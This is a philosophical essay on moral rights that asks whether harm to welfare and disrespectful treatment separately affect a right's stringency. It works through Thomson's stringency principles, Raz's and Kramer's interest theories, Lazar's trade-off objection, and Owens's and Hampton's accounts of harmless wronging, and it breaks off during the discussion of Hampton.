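# Relational and material interests behind rights, and whether they are independent

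## The two interests, and three ways they could be independent

A moral right is a claim that one person has on the conduct of others. Most people believe they have rights against assault, theft and deception, but moral philosophers have long disagreed about where such rights come from. They seem to come partly from what victims lose, such as their health, money or plans, and partly from how victims are treated. A thief who takes a coat leaves the owner colder, and also acts as if the owner had no say. Some philosophers count bad treatment as one more loss. Others consider it a separate reason why people have rights, or even the whole reason. The choice between these views affects how strong particular rights turn out to be.

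In the following two cases, the loss is the same and only the treatment differs. Ruth and Daniel are night guards in different buildings, and each has fallen asleep on duty. A stranger fleeing a killer runs through Ruth's building and slams a steel door behind him, though he can see her hand resting on the frame. The door cuts off her little finger. In Daniel's building, another stranger fleeing another killer can get out only through a gate that opens to Daniel's fingerprint. Daniel is too heavy to carry that far, so the stranger cuts off Daniel's little finger, uses it to open the gate, and escapes.

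Ruth and Daniel lose the same finger, suffer the same pain and face the same future with nine fingers. But Ruth's finger was merely in the way, and the stranger would have got away just as well if she had stayed at home that night. The other stranger's plan would have failed without Daniel, because his finger was the key. Many people will feel that Daniel has a complaint that Ruth lacks. Kant's Formula of Humanity is the best-known attempt to turn that complaint into a principle, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* traces the formula through its modern descendants.

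### The vocabulary of rights

Ruth and Daniel both have a claim-right against the loss of a finger. To have a claim-right is to be owed a duty by someone else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005), an employee has a claim to her wages if and only if her employer has a duty to her to pay them. Philosophers call a duty owed to a particular person a directed duty. Anyone who breaches such a duty without justification wrongs that person, as well as acting wrongly.

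The person to whom one owes a duty need not be the person whose welfare it serves. In an example from *Pro Tanto Rights and the Duty to Save the Greater Number* (Kiesewetter 2023), Alan promises Carlos that he will help Belma move house. Belma gets the help, but Alan owes it to Carlos. This only suggests that rights involve something besides welfare, since Carlos may have a welfare interest of his own in being able to rely on promises.

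It is sometimes permissible to act against someone's rights. In *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977), Thomson imagines a child who will die without a certain drug. The only dose within reach is in a locked box on someone's back porch, and the owner is out of town. Thomson thinks we may break open the box and give the child the drug. We infringe the owner's rights, because we act against them, but we do not violate them, because saving the child's life is sufficient justification.

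Some philosophers would say that the owner never had a right against this taking, only against takings when no child's life depends on the drug. Thomson replies that we would still have to offer to pay at least part of the cost of the box and the drug, which would be hard to explain if the owner had no right that we leave them alone. This is a good reply, but Thomson's own account of the payment weakens it a little. On that account, we owe only enough that the owner bears the same share of the cost as each of the rest of us. Someone could accept that as a fair way to split the cost of a rescue without thinking that the rescuers had infringed any right.

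Thomson says it would not have been permissible to save the child if that had required killing the owner, because the right not to be killed is more stringent than a right over a box. A right's stringency is its strength, measured by how much must be at stake before someone may infringe it. An absolute right would be infinitely stringent, so nothing could justify infringing it. Thomson doubts that every other right has one fixed degree of stringency, since stringency may vary with the holder's circumstances, and sometimes with how the holder acquired the right.

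Asking how stringent a right is makes sense only if rights can be outweighed. Brink (2023), in *Two Conceptions of Rights*, points out that people use the word "right" in two ways. Sometimes they mean an important consideration that usually, but not always, settles a moral argument. At other times they mean only the entitlement someone has once all the considerations have been weighed. A right in the second sense can't be outweighed, so questions about stringency apply only to rights in the first sense.

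The philosopher Jonathan Quong measures a right's stringency by how much force against someone else an infringement would have to prevent to be justified. He then uses the result to determine how much force the right-holder may use in self-defence. *Quong on Proportionality in Self-defense and the "Stringency Principle"* objects that Quong gives no reason for looking only at permissible infringements. One could instead start from self-defence and ask how much force Daniel would have been permitted to use to keep his finger. The two measures may always agree, but that would need an argument. The measure by permissible infringement is the relevant one for deciding when a right gives way to a greater good.

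### What "interest" means

Ruth and Daniel have a material interest in keeping their fingers. Material interests are interests in not ending up worse off in body, mind, property or prospects. One person harms another by setting back these interests, making that person worse off than they would otherwise have been. Bowen (2022), in *Robust Rights and Harmless Wronging*, calls this the standard account of harm. On this account, the strangers harm Ruth and Daniel equally, since each victim would otherwise have kept ten fingers. Daniel also has a relational interest, which is an interest in how other people treat him. The stranger who used his finger as a key set back that interest too.

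Authors use different terms for this distinction. Lazar, in *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, distinguishes harm from "wrong" or disrespect, and traces them to a person's well-being and their status as an equal member of the moral community. Status here means a person's standing as someone to whom others owe duties, regardless of how well their life goes. Nagel, in *The Value of Inviolability* (2008), describes rights that forbid others to violate, sacrifice or use individuals in certain ways, even for valuable ends.

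The word "interest" is more problematic than the other labels. In *The Nature of Rights*, Raz (1988) defines an interest as an aspect of well-being. Raz thinks rights are valuable because well-being is, so we must weigh them against other valuable ends and cannot treat them as trumps. Anyone who speaks of a "relational interest" in Raz's sense concedes that bad treatment makes a life go worse, which is one of the main points in dispute.

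David Owens uses the word "interest" more broadly. He believes that people have "normative interests", such as an interest in its being the case that others wrong them by using their property without their consent. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, objects that this explains nothing. Healey gives the example of someone who accuses a man of wronging a person on another continent by singing a nursery rhyme, because the distant person has an interest in his not singing. We would want to know how the singing could make that person's life go worse. Owens similarly needs to explain why a life goes better merely because a certain act counts as a wrong, and Healey finds no such explanation.

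Healey's objection is persuasive against anyone who wants interests to explain rights. It has less force against someone who uses "interest" loosely, for anything in which a person has a legitimate stake. In that sense, Daniel obviously has an interest in strangers not using his finger to open gates, but calling this an interest doesn't explain why his stake matters. "Relational interest" is best understood in the loose sense because that leaves open whether relational interests are part of welfare.

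### Occurrence, ground and weight

Philosophers who say that the two interests are independent may mean any of several things. One is that either interest can be damaged without the other, which we can call separate occurrence. Lazar gives a case of harm without bad treatment: someone in the Alps calls out to a friend and sets off an avalanche that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, which hurts a third person. The victim is worse off, but the caller has shown no disrespect. Bad treatment can also occur without harm. Suppose the fingerprint reader is beside Daniel's chair, and the stranger lifts Daniel's hand while he sleeps, presses the finger to the reader and lays the hand back. Daniel loses nothing and never finds out, but the stranger has used him.

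Separate ground is the claim that the relational interest matters for some reason other than its effect on welfare. Someone might say it was bad for the stranger to use Daniel as a key because people who discover such things feel humiliated, or because serving as another person's tool is itself a misfortune. Both answers make welfare the reason, although the second misfortune doesn't depend on Daniel's feelings. Someone who accepts separate ground thinks Daniel would have his complaint even if the use of his finger, as distinct from its loss, made his life no worse in any respect.

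Separate weight is the claim that the relational interest adds the same amount to a right's stringency whatever the size of the harm. Suppose the loss of a finger contributes 10 to a right's stringency and a scratch contributes 1. Using a person might add a fixed amount, say 5, or it might multiply the harm's contribution, say by 1.5. These figures are invented, and nobody thinks we can measure stringency so exactly.

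| What the stranger does | Use adds 5 | Use multiplies by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes off a finger as a side effect | 10 | 10 |
| Cuts off a finger in order to use it | 15 | 15 |
| Scratches someone in the course of using that person | 6 | 1.5 |
| Uses a sleeping person's fingerprint, without harm | 5 | 0 |

Separate weight is true under the adding rule and false under the multiplying rule. Both rules give the same result for Ruth and Daniel, so we can't use the original pair to choose between them. The rules differ over small harms, and most of all where there is no harm, because the multiplying rule would then give the right a stringency of zero and any good, however small, would override it.

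Philosophers can and do accept one kind of independence while rejecting another. Bowen, for example, accepts a form of separate occurrence but not separate ground. Bowen describes a woman who plays a single round of Russian roulette on her sleeping housemate. No bullet fires, and the housemate is no worse off. Bowen thinks the shooter violated the housemate's right anyway, so people can be wronged without being harmed. But Bowen still wants to explain the right in terms of welfare, because the act could easily have killed the housemate.

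Lazar comes close to the reverse. Lazar accepts separate ground, because disrespect gives us a reason against violating rights that does not reduce to harm, but also holds that every violation of a right sets back some interest of the holder's. If we have a right against a trespasser who leaves everything as he found it, Lazar argues, this must be because we have an interest in exclusive control of our property, and the trespasser has damaged that interest. Lazar therefore accepts only half of separate occurrence, since harm can occur without disrespect but a right cannot be violated without harm.

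An interest can also have separate weight without separate ground, or the reverse. Someone who thinks that being used makes a life worse by the same amount each time believes in separate weight but not separate ground. Someone who favours the multiplying rule can believe in separate ground without separate weight, by holding that use matters apart from welfare. Lazar's own view of weight is mixed. If a man punches two people, breaking one's nose and only bruising the other's cheek, Lazar thinks he has disrespected them equally, because he has violated the same right. But Lazar also thinks it is more disrespectful to violate a right to bodily integrity than a right to a parking space, and more disrespectful to violate a right deliberately than carelessly.

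### Four positions, and what hangs on them

Most of the debate takes place between four positions.

- The stringency of a right depends on how much harm its infringement would do to the holder, and the way others treat the holder matters only through its bearing on that harm.
- Bad treatment matters in itself, but it does so because it is one of the ways in which a life can go badly, so welfare still accounts for the whole of the right.
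- A right rests both on an interest of the holder's and on the holder's status as an equal, and neither would be enough without the other.
- Rights express a status that every person has, an inviolability that makes it impermissible to harm people in certain ways even for a greater good, and this status does not depend on how much harm a particular infringement does.

The choice between these positions affects when we may override a right. If only the harm counts, any good large enough to justify slamming the door on Ruth's hand also justifies cutting off Daniel's finger. On the other positions, a good might be large enough to justify the stranger in slamming the door but not in cutting off the finger.

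In some familiar cases, harm to the victim does not seem to settle whether an act is permissible. Brink assumes that a surgeon may not kill one patient to save two, although killing one innocent person may be permissible to save some very large number of lives. Thomson considers a villain who will kill five people unless you kill Charles. Death is presumably as bad for each of the five as it is for Charles, and if you refuse, more people will have their rights violated. Thomson nevertheless thinks it clear that you may not kill him. So it is not enough to count rights violations as bad outcomes and then choose the act that leads to the fewest. Each of the four positions must explain why five equal rights do not outweigh Charles's, and that explanation need not be the same as the one for why a right not to be killed is stronger than a right over a box.

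The positions also differ over what a wrongdoer owes afterwards. Lazar argues that money can compensate for the harm but not the disrespect, while an apology may address the disrespect but still leave the victim with medical bills. This division is harder to defend if bad treatment is itself a loss of welfare, because a large enough payment might in principle make up for both. Lazar would reply that a plausible welfare theory must treat disrespect as so different from every other loss that money could not repair it on that theory either.

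Someone who justifiably infringes a right usually still owes the right-holder something. Kiesewetter thinks a full apology would be too much to expect in such cases, if apologizing means admitting to a wrong. But a person who justifiably breaks a promise still has reason to say sorry, to regret having failed the promisee, and to help with any resulting losses. A bystander could wish things had gone differently, but could not have that kind of regret.

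Spafford (2025), in *Rights Infringement, Compensation, and Luck Egalitarianism*, disputes the part about costs. Suppose a computer glitch sends an email from your account giving someone permission to do something, and the recipient does it in good faith, at great expense to you. The recipient has infringed your right but was neither careless nor malicious, and Spafford thinks it unfair for the recipient alone to have to pay. Spafford therefore rejects the general rule that whoever infringes a right thereby has a special duty to compensate its holder. On this view, Ruth and Daniel could not send the strangers their hospital bills simply because the strangers had infringed their rights. They would need a further reason, such as that both strangers knew what they were doing.

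## The view that harm sets the strength of a right

If the strength of a right depends only on harm, Ruth and Daniel have equally strong rights, because each stands to lose a finger. According to Bowen, most theories of rights hold that, other things being equal, a right is stronger the more harm its holder would suffer from a violation, so they have trouble explaining wrongs that do no harm.

Many people who find the view attractive also accept an interest theory of rights, on which a right exists because, or only if, someone's duty protects some part of the holder's welfare. But one can accept either without the other, since an interest theory concerns who has rights, and perhaps why, while the view about harm concerns how strong those rights are.

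### The interest theories of Raz and Kramer

Raz holds that a person has a right if and only if they can have rights and, other things being equal, some aspect of their well-being is a sufficient reason to hold someone else to be under a duty.

Raz speaks of an aspect of well-being because a right can be bad for its holder overall. People sometimes own property that is more trouble than it is worth, but their right to it still serves the interests they have as owners. Similarly, a promised act may be of no use to the person who received the promise, but Raz thinks everyone has an interest in being able to form voluntary bonds with others, and that this interest grounds the right. So Raz can explain why Alan owes it to Carlos to help Belma move house, even if Carlos gets nothing out of the move.

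The interest must also be a sufficient reason for a duty. Promoting someone's interests is often kind without being a duty, and then that person has no right to our help. The phrase "other things being equal" allows for competing considerations. People have a right to free expression, for example, but if the case for protecting reputations is stronger than the case for letting people libel each other, they have no right to libel. Mullins (2019), in *Rights, Roles, and Interests*, takes Raz's "sufficient reason" to be a reason for the duty to exist, rather than a reason for saying or accepting that someone has it.

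The philosopher Frances Kamm doubts that the holder's interest is always enough to justify a right. A journalist's interest in publishing a story seems too small to justify requiring everyone else not to interfere. That duty seems worth imposing mostly because readers benefit. Mullins replies that filling a socially valuable role is part of what makes a person's own life go well, so the benefit to readers increases the journalist's interest too.

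This may be enough to save Raz's definition, but it doesn't help the view that harm sets the strength of a right. Raz's example is journalists' right to protect their sources, which people normally justify by the public value of the information journalists collect. This right could be very strong even if a journalist would lose little by having to name a source. So Raz's theory seems to allow some rights to be stronger than the harm to their holders would suggest.

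The last part of the definition is the duty. One right can ground several duties, and these need not guarantee everything the right protects. My right to personal security gives you a duty not to assault or imprison me, but not a duty to protect me from every accident. Raz also thinks that a duty is more than a strong reason, because it pre-empts some opposing reasons, replacing them instead of competing with them.

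Raz nevertheless denies that a right deserves more weight than the interest behind it. He argues that respecting people just is giving proper weight to their interests, so respect can't add any further weight. This is his reply to the objection that rights express respect for persons, and that respect is not a matter of anyone's welfare. If he is right, any disrespect in cutting off Daniel's finger consisted in giving too little weight to his interests, and the stranger who slammed the door on Ruth may likewise have given too little weight to hers.

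Another legal philosopher, Matthew Kramer, published a revised interest theory in 2024. Under his theory, a being holds a claim-right if and only if it belongs to the class of beings that can have rights and the corresponding duty protects something about its situation that usually does such beings more good than harm. This protection must be inherent in the duty, which excludes people who benefit only by luck. If an employer owes Doris $500 for a week's work, her grocer may hope to get some of that money. But the employer can fulfill the duty without the grocer getting any of it, so only Doris has a right to be paid.

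For Raz, the holder's interest is the reason for the duty. Kramer thinks the reason for the duty can be something else, and uses the interest only to identify who holds the right. One of Kramer's examples is Josef Mengele, who tortured and murdered prisoners at Auschwitz. Kramer thinks that if Mengele had been captured after the war, he would have had a right not to be tortured as punishment. In Kramer's view, officials would have had to hold back for the sake of their own moral integrity and that of their system of government, and Mengele's interest in avoiding agony would have done nothing to justify the right.

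Kramer's theory therefore gives little support to the idea that harm sets the strength of a right. If harm were the measure, Mengele's right not to be tortured would be very stringent, because torture would have been terrible for him. But it would be odd if his pain determined how strong the officials' duty not to torture him was, yet played no part in explaining why they had that duty.

### Thomson's principles of stringency

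In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) carefully states the view that stringency depends on harm. She starts from what she calls the Tradeoff Idea: it is permissible to infringe a claim if and only if this would be sufficiently much better for the people who benefit than respecting the claim would be for its holder. She treats what is good or bad for someone as objective, so something can be bad for you even if you never find out about it.

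Thomson thinks no single amount counts as "sufficiently much better" for every claim, because a more stringent claim requires a larger gain. She then proposes two principles about stringency.

- The Aggravation Principle: if X has a claim that Y do a certain thing, then the worse Y makes things for X by failing to do it, the more stringent the claim is.
- The Comparison Principle: X1's claim that Y1 do one thing is more stringent than X2's claim that Y2 do another if and only if Y1's failure makes things worse for X1 than Y2's failure makes things for X2.

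Suppose you could save four lives by kicking A in the shin, which would cause him a brief pain and a bruise. Thomson thinks you may kick him. B has a strange disease that makes any kick in the shin fatal, so kicking him would make things far worse for him than kicking A would for A. By the Aggravation Principle, B's claim not to be kicked is therefore very stringent, and by the Comparison Principle it is much more stringent than A's. Thomson does not think that saving four lives on balance is enough to justify killing someone, so you may not kick B.

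Thomson argues that if you have a claim against someone's doing one thing, and another claim against what they would do by means of it, the first claim is at least as stringent as the second. She therefore rejects the view that B has a weak claim against being kicked, just as A does, and a separate, strong claim against being killed. She supports this with the example of cutting off someone's legs, which is a particularly grave wrong because it permanently cripples them. If legs grew back like fingernails, cutting them off might still be wrong, as it is wrong to shave off a man's beard without his permission, but we wouldn't have the same reason to think it so serious.

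Thomson goes further in the case of Nicholas, who is wired to my doorbell and a battery. Ordinarily Nicholas has no claim against my pressing my doorbell. But if pressing it will kill him, she thinks he has a claim that I not press it, and that this claim is at least as stringent as his claim that I not kill him.

Thomson says that both principles will need qualification, and calls the Tradeoff Idea "grossly oversimple". Whether we may infringe a claim also depends on things that don't affect how stringent it is. For example, a driver whose brakes have failed and who must hit either Lewis or Michael may toss a coin and kill the loser, even though both men have very stringent claims and nobody gains overall. It also matters whether the agent could have achieved the same good without infringing any claim.

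Thomson can treat two claims as equally stringent even when it is permissible to infringe only one of them, which helps her with hard cases. Most people think that a passer-by may turn a runaway trolley away from five people and towards one, but that a surgeon may not cut up one healthy person to save five patients who need his organs. One person loses his life in each case, so the two claims are equally stringent under the Comparison Principle. Thomson accepts that a theory of rights has to explain why one act is permissible and the other isn't. A defender of the principles could similarly say that perhaps it is harder to justify cutting off Daniel's finger, although his claim is no more stringent than Ruth's. But if we measure stringency by how much must be at stake before an infringement is permissible, the defender needs an independent reason not to count this difference as a difference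 in stringency.

### What the view explains

Even so, there are good reasons to measure the strength of a right by harm. The right not to be maimed is stronger than the right not to be pinched, and the obvious explanation is that being maimed is much worse. When we vary only the harm, as Thomson does with the two shins, the strength of the right seems to vary with it, which is hard to explain if harm is irrelevant.

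The view also plausibly explains why rights that come from the same source can differ in strength. Thomson thinks that claims based on promises are, as such, no more or less stringent than any other claims. Suppose I promise one neighbour that I will return a novel on Tuesday, and another that I will bring her insulin on Tuesday. The promises have the same form, but I would need a much better excuse to break the second, because that neighbour could die without her insulin.

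An interest theory can also explain whom we owe our duties to. Bowen points out that if a duty exists because of your welfare, it is easy to see why people owe it to you, and why someone who breaches it wrongs you rather than merely acting wrongly. The breach is a failure to respond to facts about you. A theory that leaves welfare out must link the duty to the person with the right to complain in some other way.

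Perhaps the best argument for the view is that it explains why people care about their rights. If you could keep only one of two rights, you would normally have reason to keep the one that protects you from the greater loss. If rights exist for our benefit, we would expect the stronger right to be the one we would least like to lose, and it usually is. It would be strange if morality protected people most strongly against things that barely affect their lives and left them relatively exposed to what they most need to avoid.

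But the view has an awkward consequence for rescue. Thomson asks us to suppose that Alfred, who will die without a new heart, has a claim that the surgeon save his life. The healthy young man who could supply the heart would die without it too, so the Comparison Principle makes their claims equally stringent. The surgeon would then be allowed to toss a coin to decide which of them lives, which is plainly wrong. The consequence is even worse in Bert's case. He will die unless he gets a kidney, while the young man could live with only one, so Bert's claim would be more stringent and the surgeon could take the kidney by force.

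Thomson's solution is to deny that anyone has a claim to be saved. It would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child, but in her view the child's desperate need and the ease of helping explain this without supposing that the child has a claim. This is consistent but hard to accept. Preda (2024), in *Interest-Based Rights, Peremptoriness, and Exclusionary Reasons*, finds it more plausible that a drowning child always has a right to be saved, which bystanders sometimes justifiably infringe. Someone who agrees with Preda could take the cases of Alfred and Bert as evidence against the Comparison Principle, since a claim to be saved from death would have to be weaker than a claim not to be killed, even though the loss is the same. If Thomson is right, harm ranks the claims we have but doesn't determine which ones we have, since Alfred stands to lose as much as anyone and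 has no claim.

### The trade-off objection

In *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, Lazar argues that a right based only on interests would protect its holder too little. Suppose A's only reason not to do something is an interest of B's worth x, and A would gain x + 1 by doing it. Then A has more reason to do it than not to. The same is true if A and three other people would each gain (x + 1)/4. A may not even have a duty to B, because B's interest may no longer be a sufficient reason for one.

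Suppose losing a finger is a loss of 100 for Daniel, and a burglar could use the finger to open the gate and steal something worth 101 to the burglar. If only the interests count, the burglar may cut off the finger. Lazar thinks anyone who isn't a utilitarian should find such trade-offs obviously wrong, and that it would be impermissible to harm someone for one's own benefit even if the benefit were considerably greater than the harm. A right that protects an interest only against less valuable interests adds nothing, because the interest already outweighs them.

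One could deny that rights have to add anything, but Lazar's objection doesn't depend on every right being strong. Raz already refuses to treat rights as trumps, and Rumbold challenges the general idea that rights, simply as rights, tend to override or exclude competing considerations. This is partly right, because some rights are trivial. But the objection requires only that Daniel's right should stop the burglar, and a theory that can't explain this has a problem, whatever it implies about trivial rights such as those over parking spaces.

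Raz's account of duty offers a more promising reply. If a duty pre-empts some competing reasons, perhaps the burglar's profit is one of them. It would then be a mistake for him to weigh his 101 at all. Preda discusses this kind of reply at length and finds several problems with it.

The most damaging problem is that, on Raz's account, we have to weigh an interest against conflicting considerations before we know whether there is a duty. If the burglar's 101 outweighs Daniel's 100 at that stage, there is no duty, and so nothing to exclude the profit. A follower of Raz could answer that we do the weighing in general terms. People's interest in keeping their fingers easily outweighs other people's interest in being free to take them, so there is a general duty, and the burglar can't reopen the question just because his own figures are favourable. I think this is the best answer available, but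 it fits badly with Raz's view that general rights are only prima facie grounds for particular rights and may be overridden on particular occasions. We would still need to know why the burglar's case isn't one of those occasions.

Another problem is that exclusionary reasons, Raz's term for reasons not to act on certain other reasons, rule out motives rather than actions. Preda imagines promising to meet a friend for lunch, then not wanting to go because the weather has turned bad. The promise excludes staying at home for that reason. But if she stays at home because another friend is having a crisis, she hasn't acted on the excluded reason, even though she has done what it recommended. Likewise, excluding a burglar's own profit as a reason wouldn't rule out a burglary he commits only to pay his sister's medical bills. We could exclude benefits to other people as well, but then we might also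 have to forbid breaking into the box on the porch to get the drug for the dying child.

So we need a line between the sister's bills and the child's life, and it is hard to draw one without asking how much is at stake. Preda makes a similar point about the lunch. Bad weather is no excuse, but a terrible migraine seems to be one, although both are reasons of personal convenience. Exclusionary reasons are supposed to exclude other reasons by kind, not by weight, yet here weight seems to determine which reasons are excluded. Weight also seems to decide the outcome when two duties conflict, since Raz's followers usually settle such conflicts by weighing the interests behind the duties.

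Zanghellini (2017), in *Raz on Rights*, is more optimistic, and argues that Raz's theory can allow rights to take qualitative precedence over conflicting considerations. Even if it can, Lazar can still ask why Daniel's interest should take precedence, since the burglar's gain is also an aspect of someone's well-being.

Thomson's theory handles the burglar case more easily, because it lets a claim give way only to a gain that is sufficiently much better. Thomson thinks it plain that we may not infringe a claim just to save one other person from a comparable loss. This rules out infringing a claim for a gain of x + 1, but large numbers of small gains remain a problem. In a related argument, Lazar imagines one good worth 100 and many others worth 0.01 each. If they are all commensurable, 10,001 of the small goods outweigh the large one, so we could permissibly violate someone's bodily integrity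 to amuse a large enough crowd.

Thomson's answer is the High-Threshold Thesis, which permits infringing a claim only if at least one person's gain would justify the infringement by itself. Small gains to different people never add up to a justification. The table applies these rules to an act that makes Daniel worse off by 100. It assumes, for illustration, that "sufficiently much" means at least ten times his loss.

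| Who gains from the act | Any net gain is enough | The total gain must be ten times the loss | One person's gain must be ten times the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The burglar gains 101 | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| Four people gain 25.25 each | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| 10,001 people gain 0.01 each | Permissible | Impermissible | Impermissible |
| A million people gain 0.01 each | Permissible | Permissible | Impermissible |
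| One person gains 2,000 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

If we require a larger total gain, none of Lazar's own figures would justify infringing the right, but a larger crowd still could. The High-Threshold Thesis rules this out for crowds of any size. Unfortunately, it does so even when the crowd's interests are serious. Thomson thinks that no benefit to one person could justify killing another, and if numbers don't count, it follows that we may not kill one person to save billions. Brink, by contrast, assumes that killing one innocent person may be permissible when enough lives depend on it.

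Thomson suspects that people who share Brink's intuition are really thinking that the one person ought to volunteer. That may be so, but people also ought to give blood, and we may not take it from them by force. This seems right about blood but is much less convincing when the alternative is the death of billions, and Thomson doesn't rest any of her later arguments on the thesis. She does insist that there must be some limit on adding up gains, since nobody may kill a person to spare billions of others a minor headache. A more moderate limit would let us add up only gains reasonably close in size to the holder's loss, so other people's lives could count against the holder's life but their headaches could not.

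The size of Daniel's loss doesn't explain why a gain of 500 fails to justify a loss of 100, because the gain and the loss are of the same kind. Thomson accepts this. She rejects the idea that infringing claims is wrong because of its negative value, and says that when we ought not to infringe them, this is "because of what a claim is". Lazar's objection is therefore much more serious for someone who wants interests to be the whole basis of rights than for someone who only thinks that harm ranks them. If gains of up to ten times the harm never justify infringing a claim, then harm still determines which claims are stronger, wherever the number ten comes from. But this works only if the number is the same for everyone. If it should be higher for Daniel than for Ruth, because the stranger used him, then harm doesn't determine the ranking either.

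## The view that being treated badly is itself a loss of welfare

Someone who thinks Daniel's right is stronger than Ruth's can still explain rights in terms of welfare. Daniel may have lost more than she did, because a stranger also used him to escape. Being used in this way might itself be a misfortune, like going deaf or losing a friend. On this view relational interests are real, but they are part of welfare, so the strength of a right can depend on how much its holder stands to lose.

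In *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, Lazar calls this the welfarist conception and grants that it is attractively simple, since it needs only one kind of moral reason. The obvious test case is a victim who never finds out, such as Daniel in the version where he sleeps while the stranger presses his finger to the reader and leaves.

### What a victim can lose without knowing it

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure rather than pain, so they can count the distress that bad treatment causes as a loss of welfare, but not the treatment itself. They have to say that Daniel lost nothing, because he was asleep and never found out, though they can add that people who are used often do find out and suffer for it. Now suppose that nobody touched Daniel, but he hears a false rumour that somebody did and feels humiliated. A hedonist has to say that the rumour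 harms him more than being touched without ever knowing would have.

Desire theorists think a life goes well when the person gets what they want, and people can fail to get what they want without knowing it. A man who wants a faithful wife doesn't get what he wants if she is secretly having an affair. If Daniel wants nobody to use him, the stranger has frustrated that desire.

But it is doubtful that every frustrated desire makes a life worse. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg holds that a person's well-being consists in having their interests advanced. Some interests are in things we need for almost any goal, such as health and enough money, while others rest on long-range aims, such as raising a family or writing a book. Pressing Daniel's finger to a fingerprint reader doesn't obviously set back either sort of interest, unless one of his long-range aims is never to be used as a tool.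 Some people may have that aim, but it would be strange if only they had grounds to complain.

Lazar describes two people who suffer identical attacks in the street. One has such low self-esteem that she thinks she deserves to suffer, and she doesn't see the attack as an affront to her status because she doesn't believe she has any. Hedonists and desire theorists would have to say that the attacker disrespected her less than the other victim, which is surely wrong. A desire theorist could appeal to what she would want if she understood her own worth. But then she would want better treatment because she deserves it, so her worth would explain the desire, rather than the desire explaining her worth.

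That leaves objective list theories, on which some things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. If respectful treatment or control over one's own body belongs on the list, Daniel lost some welfare while he slept. Healey is sympathetic to the idea that people have an interest in such control, at least over their sexual relationships, and that others can set back this interest without otherwise affecting their lives. But Healey suspects that our belief in harmless wrongs doesn't depend on finding such an interest in every case.

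This is probably true, but it isn't a serious problem for the welfarist. We can know that something is bad for us before we can explain why, as people did with certain berries. A bigger worry is that a philosopher can add an item to the list whenever a theory needs one. We would like an independent reason to think that bad treatment belongs there, and Owens and the philosopher Jean Hampton each offer a theory that might supply it.

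### Owens on the interest in authority

In *A simple theory of promising*, Owens (2006) thinks people want more from a promise than reliable information about what someone else will do, which is the answer most philosophers have given. Suppose you will enjoy a party only if a certain guest stays away. He tells you his doctor says a vaccine will keep him in bed for the next 48 hours. This might reassure you more than a promise from someone who often changes his mind. But if the doctor is wrong, the guest is free to come, though perhaps he should warn you first. If he had promised to stay away, he would have been obliged to.

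So a promise gives you something besides information. Owens thinks it gives you the authority to decide whether the other person must do what he promised. People often want this kind of authority for its own sake. Having it is different from having control. A smoker may be fairly sure that he won't manage to quit, and still want the decision to be his rather than someone else's.

In *Shaping the Normative Landscape* (2012), Owens extends this idea well beyond promises. In a review of the book, Taylor (2013) distinguishes four "normative interests" in it. The first is the authority interest, which explains promises. The second, which explains consent, is a "permissive" interest in determining by declaration what counts as a wrong. The third is an interest in the obligations that bind friends to each other. The fourth, which explains forgiveness, is an interest in controlling when blame is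 appropriate.

The permissive interest is the one that applies to Daniel. Owens (2011) argues in *The possibility of consent* that an interest in controlling rights and obligations is distinct from an interest in controlling what happens. Daniel has an ordinary interest in keeping strangers from touching him. According to Owens, he also has an interest in controlling whether a stranger's touch wrongs him.

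Owens counts normative interests as part of welfare. In *When in Rome…*, Testini (2025) reports that Owens's later book, *Bound by Convention* (2022), treats them, like interests in food and shelter, as interests in things that improve our lives. Owens says that his daughter usually needs him to be obliged to help her, not merely to help.

Owens denies that being wronged always makes a life worse. As Taylor explains, the authority interest is an interest in a broken promise counting as a wrong, not in people keeping their promises. Suppose a spendthrift friend promises to repay a loan. The lender never expected to see the money again and would be no better off with it. If the friend doesn't pay, the lender's authority interest is still fully satisfied, because the failure to pay counts as a wrong. Owens calls this a "bare wronging", a wronging that doesn't go against any human interest, including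 normative interests.

The same is true of Daniel's fingerprint. After the stranger has left, such acts still wrong Daniel unless he consents to them, so his permissive interest is intact. Owens uses welfare to explain why it is good for Daniel to have the right, but not to explain what Daniel loses when someone breaches it, so his account alone does not show that the stranger made Daniel's life worse.

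There are also reasons to doubt Owens's own explanation. On his account, normative interests can ground wrongs only where a suitable social convention exists. Healey finds it hard to believe that the central wrong in experimenting on people without their consent depends on a convention. Owens can reply that such experiments are also wrong in another way, because they harm people and override their choices. But this commits him to two separate wrongs. A patient who freely consented to an operation could then complain that the surgeon wronged him because he, the patient, hadn't inwardly chosen it.

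Other philosophers explain the promise cases without normative interests. Taylor suggests that social practices must be fairly coarse for people to learn and follow them, so they will sometimes create obligations in unusual situations where keeping them benefits nobody. Riedener and Schwind, in *The Point of Promises*, argue that there are no bare wrongings in promising. In their view, a promise turns an existing reason to do something for the other person's sake into a duty. The spendthrift's promise would then bind him only if he already had such a reason to repay.

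### Hampton on moral injury

Hampton developed her account of what wrongdoing does to its victims while writing about punishment. *Moral Injury and the Puzzle of Immunity-Violation* (Gero 2010) sets it out in detail. Hampton follows Kant in thinking that all human beings have equal value and that nothing anyone does to them can reduce it. But a wrongdoer can deny that value, and so make the victim appear worth less than they are. Hampton calls the resulting damage moral injury.

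Gero compares people to the Book of Kells, a medieval manuscript of the Gospels. Its value makes some ways of treating it appropriate and others not, and a person who deliberately burns it denies that value. Similarly, a person's value gives rise to entitlements, and someone who disregards them denies that value. What an act expresses depends partly on social rules. Her example is beckoning with the palm up, which is usually inoffensive in the United States but disrespectful in China.

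Moral injury takes two forms. A wrongdoer may prevent people from having what their value entitles them to, such as bodily safety, or may damage other people's acknowledgement of their value. Hampton discusses a white farmer who mutilated either one of his black farmhands or the man's sons, and burned all five of them in sacks. His acts denied them bodily safety and also encouraged other farmers, other farmhands and even the victims to believe that these men lacked the value of persons. Gero points out that if the farmer had only spat on them in public, he would have done them little harm but would still have badly damaged the acknowledgement of their value.

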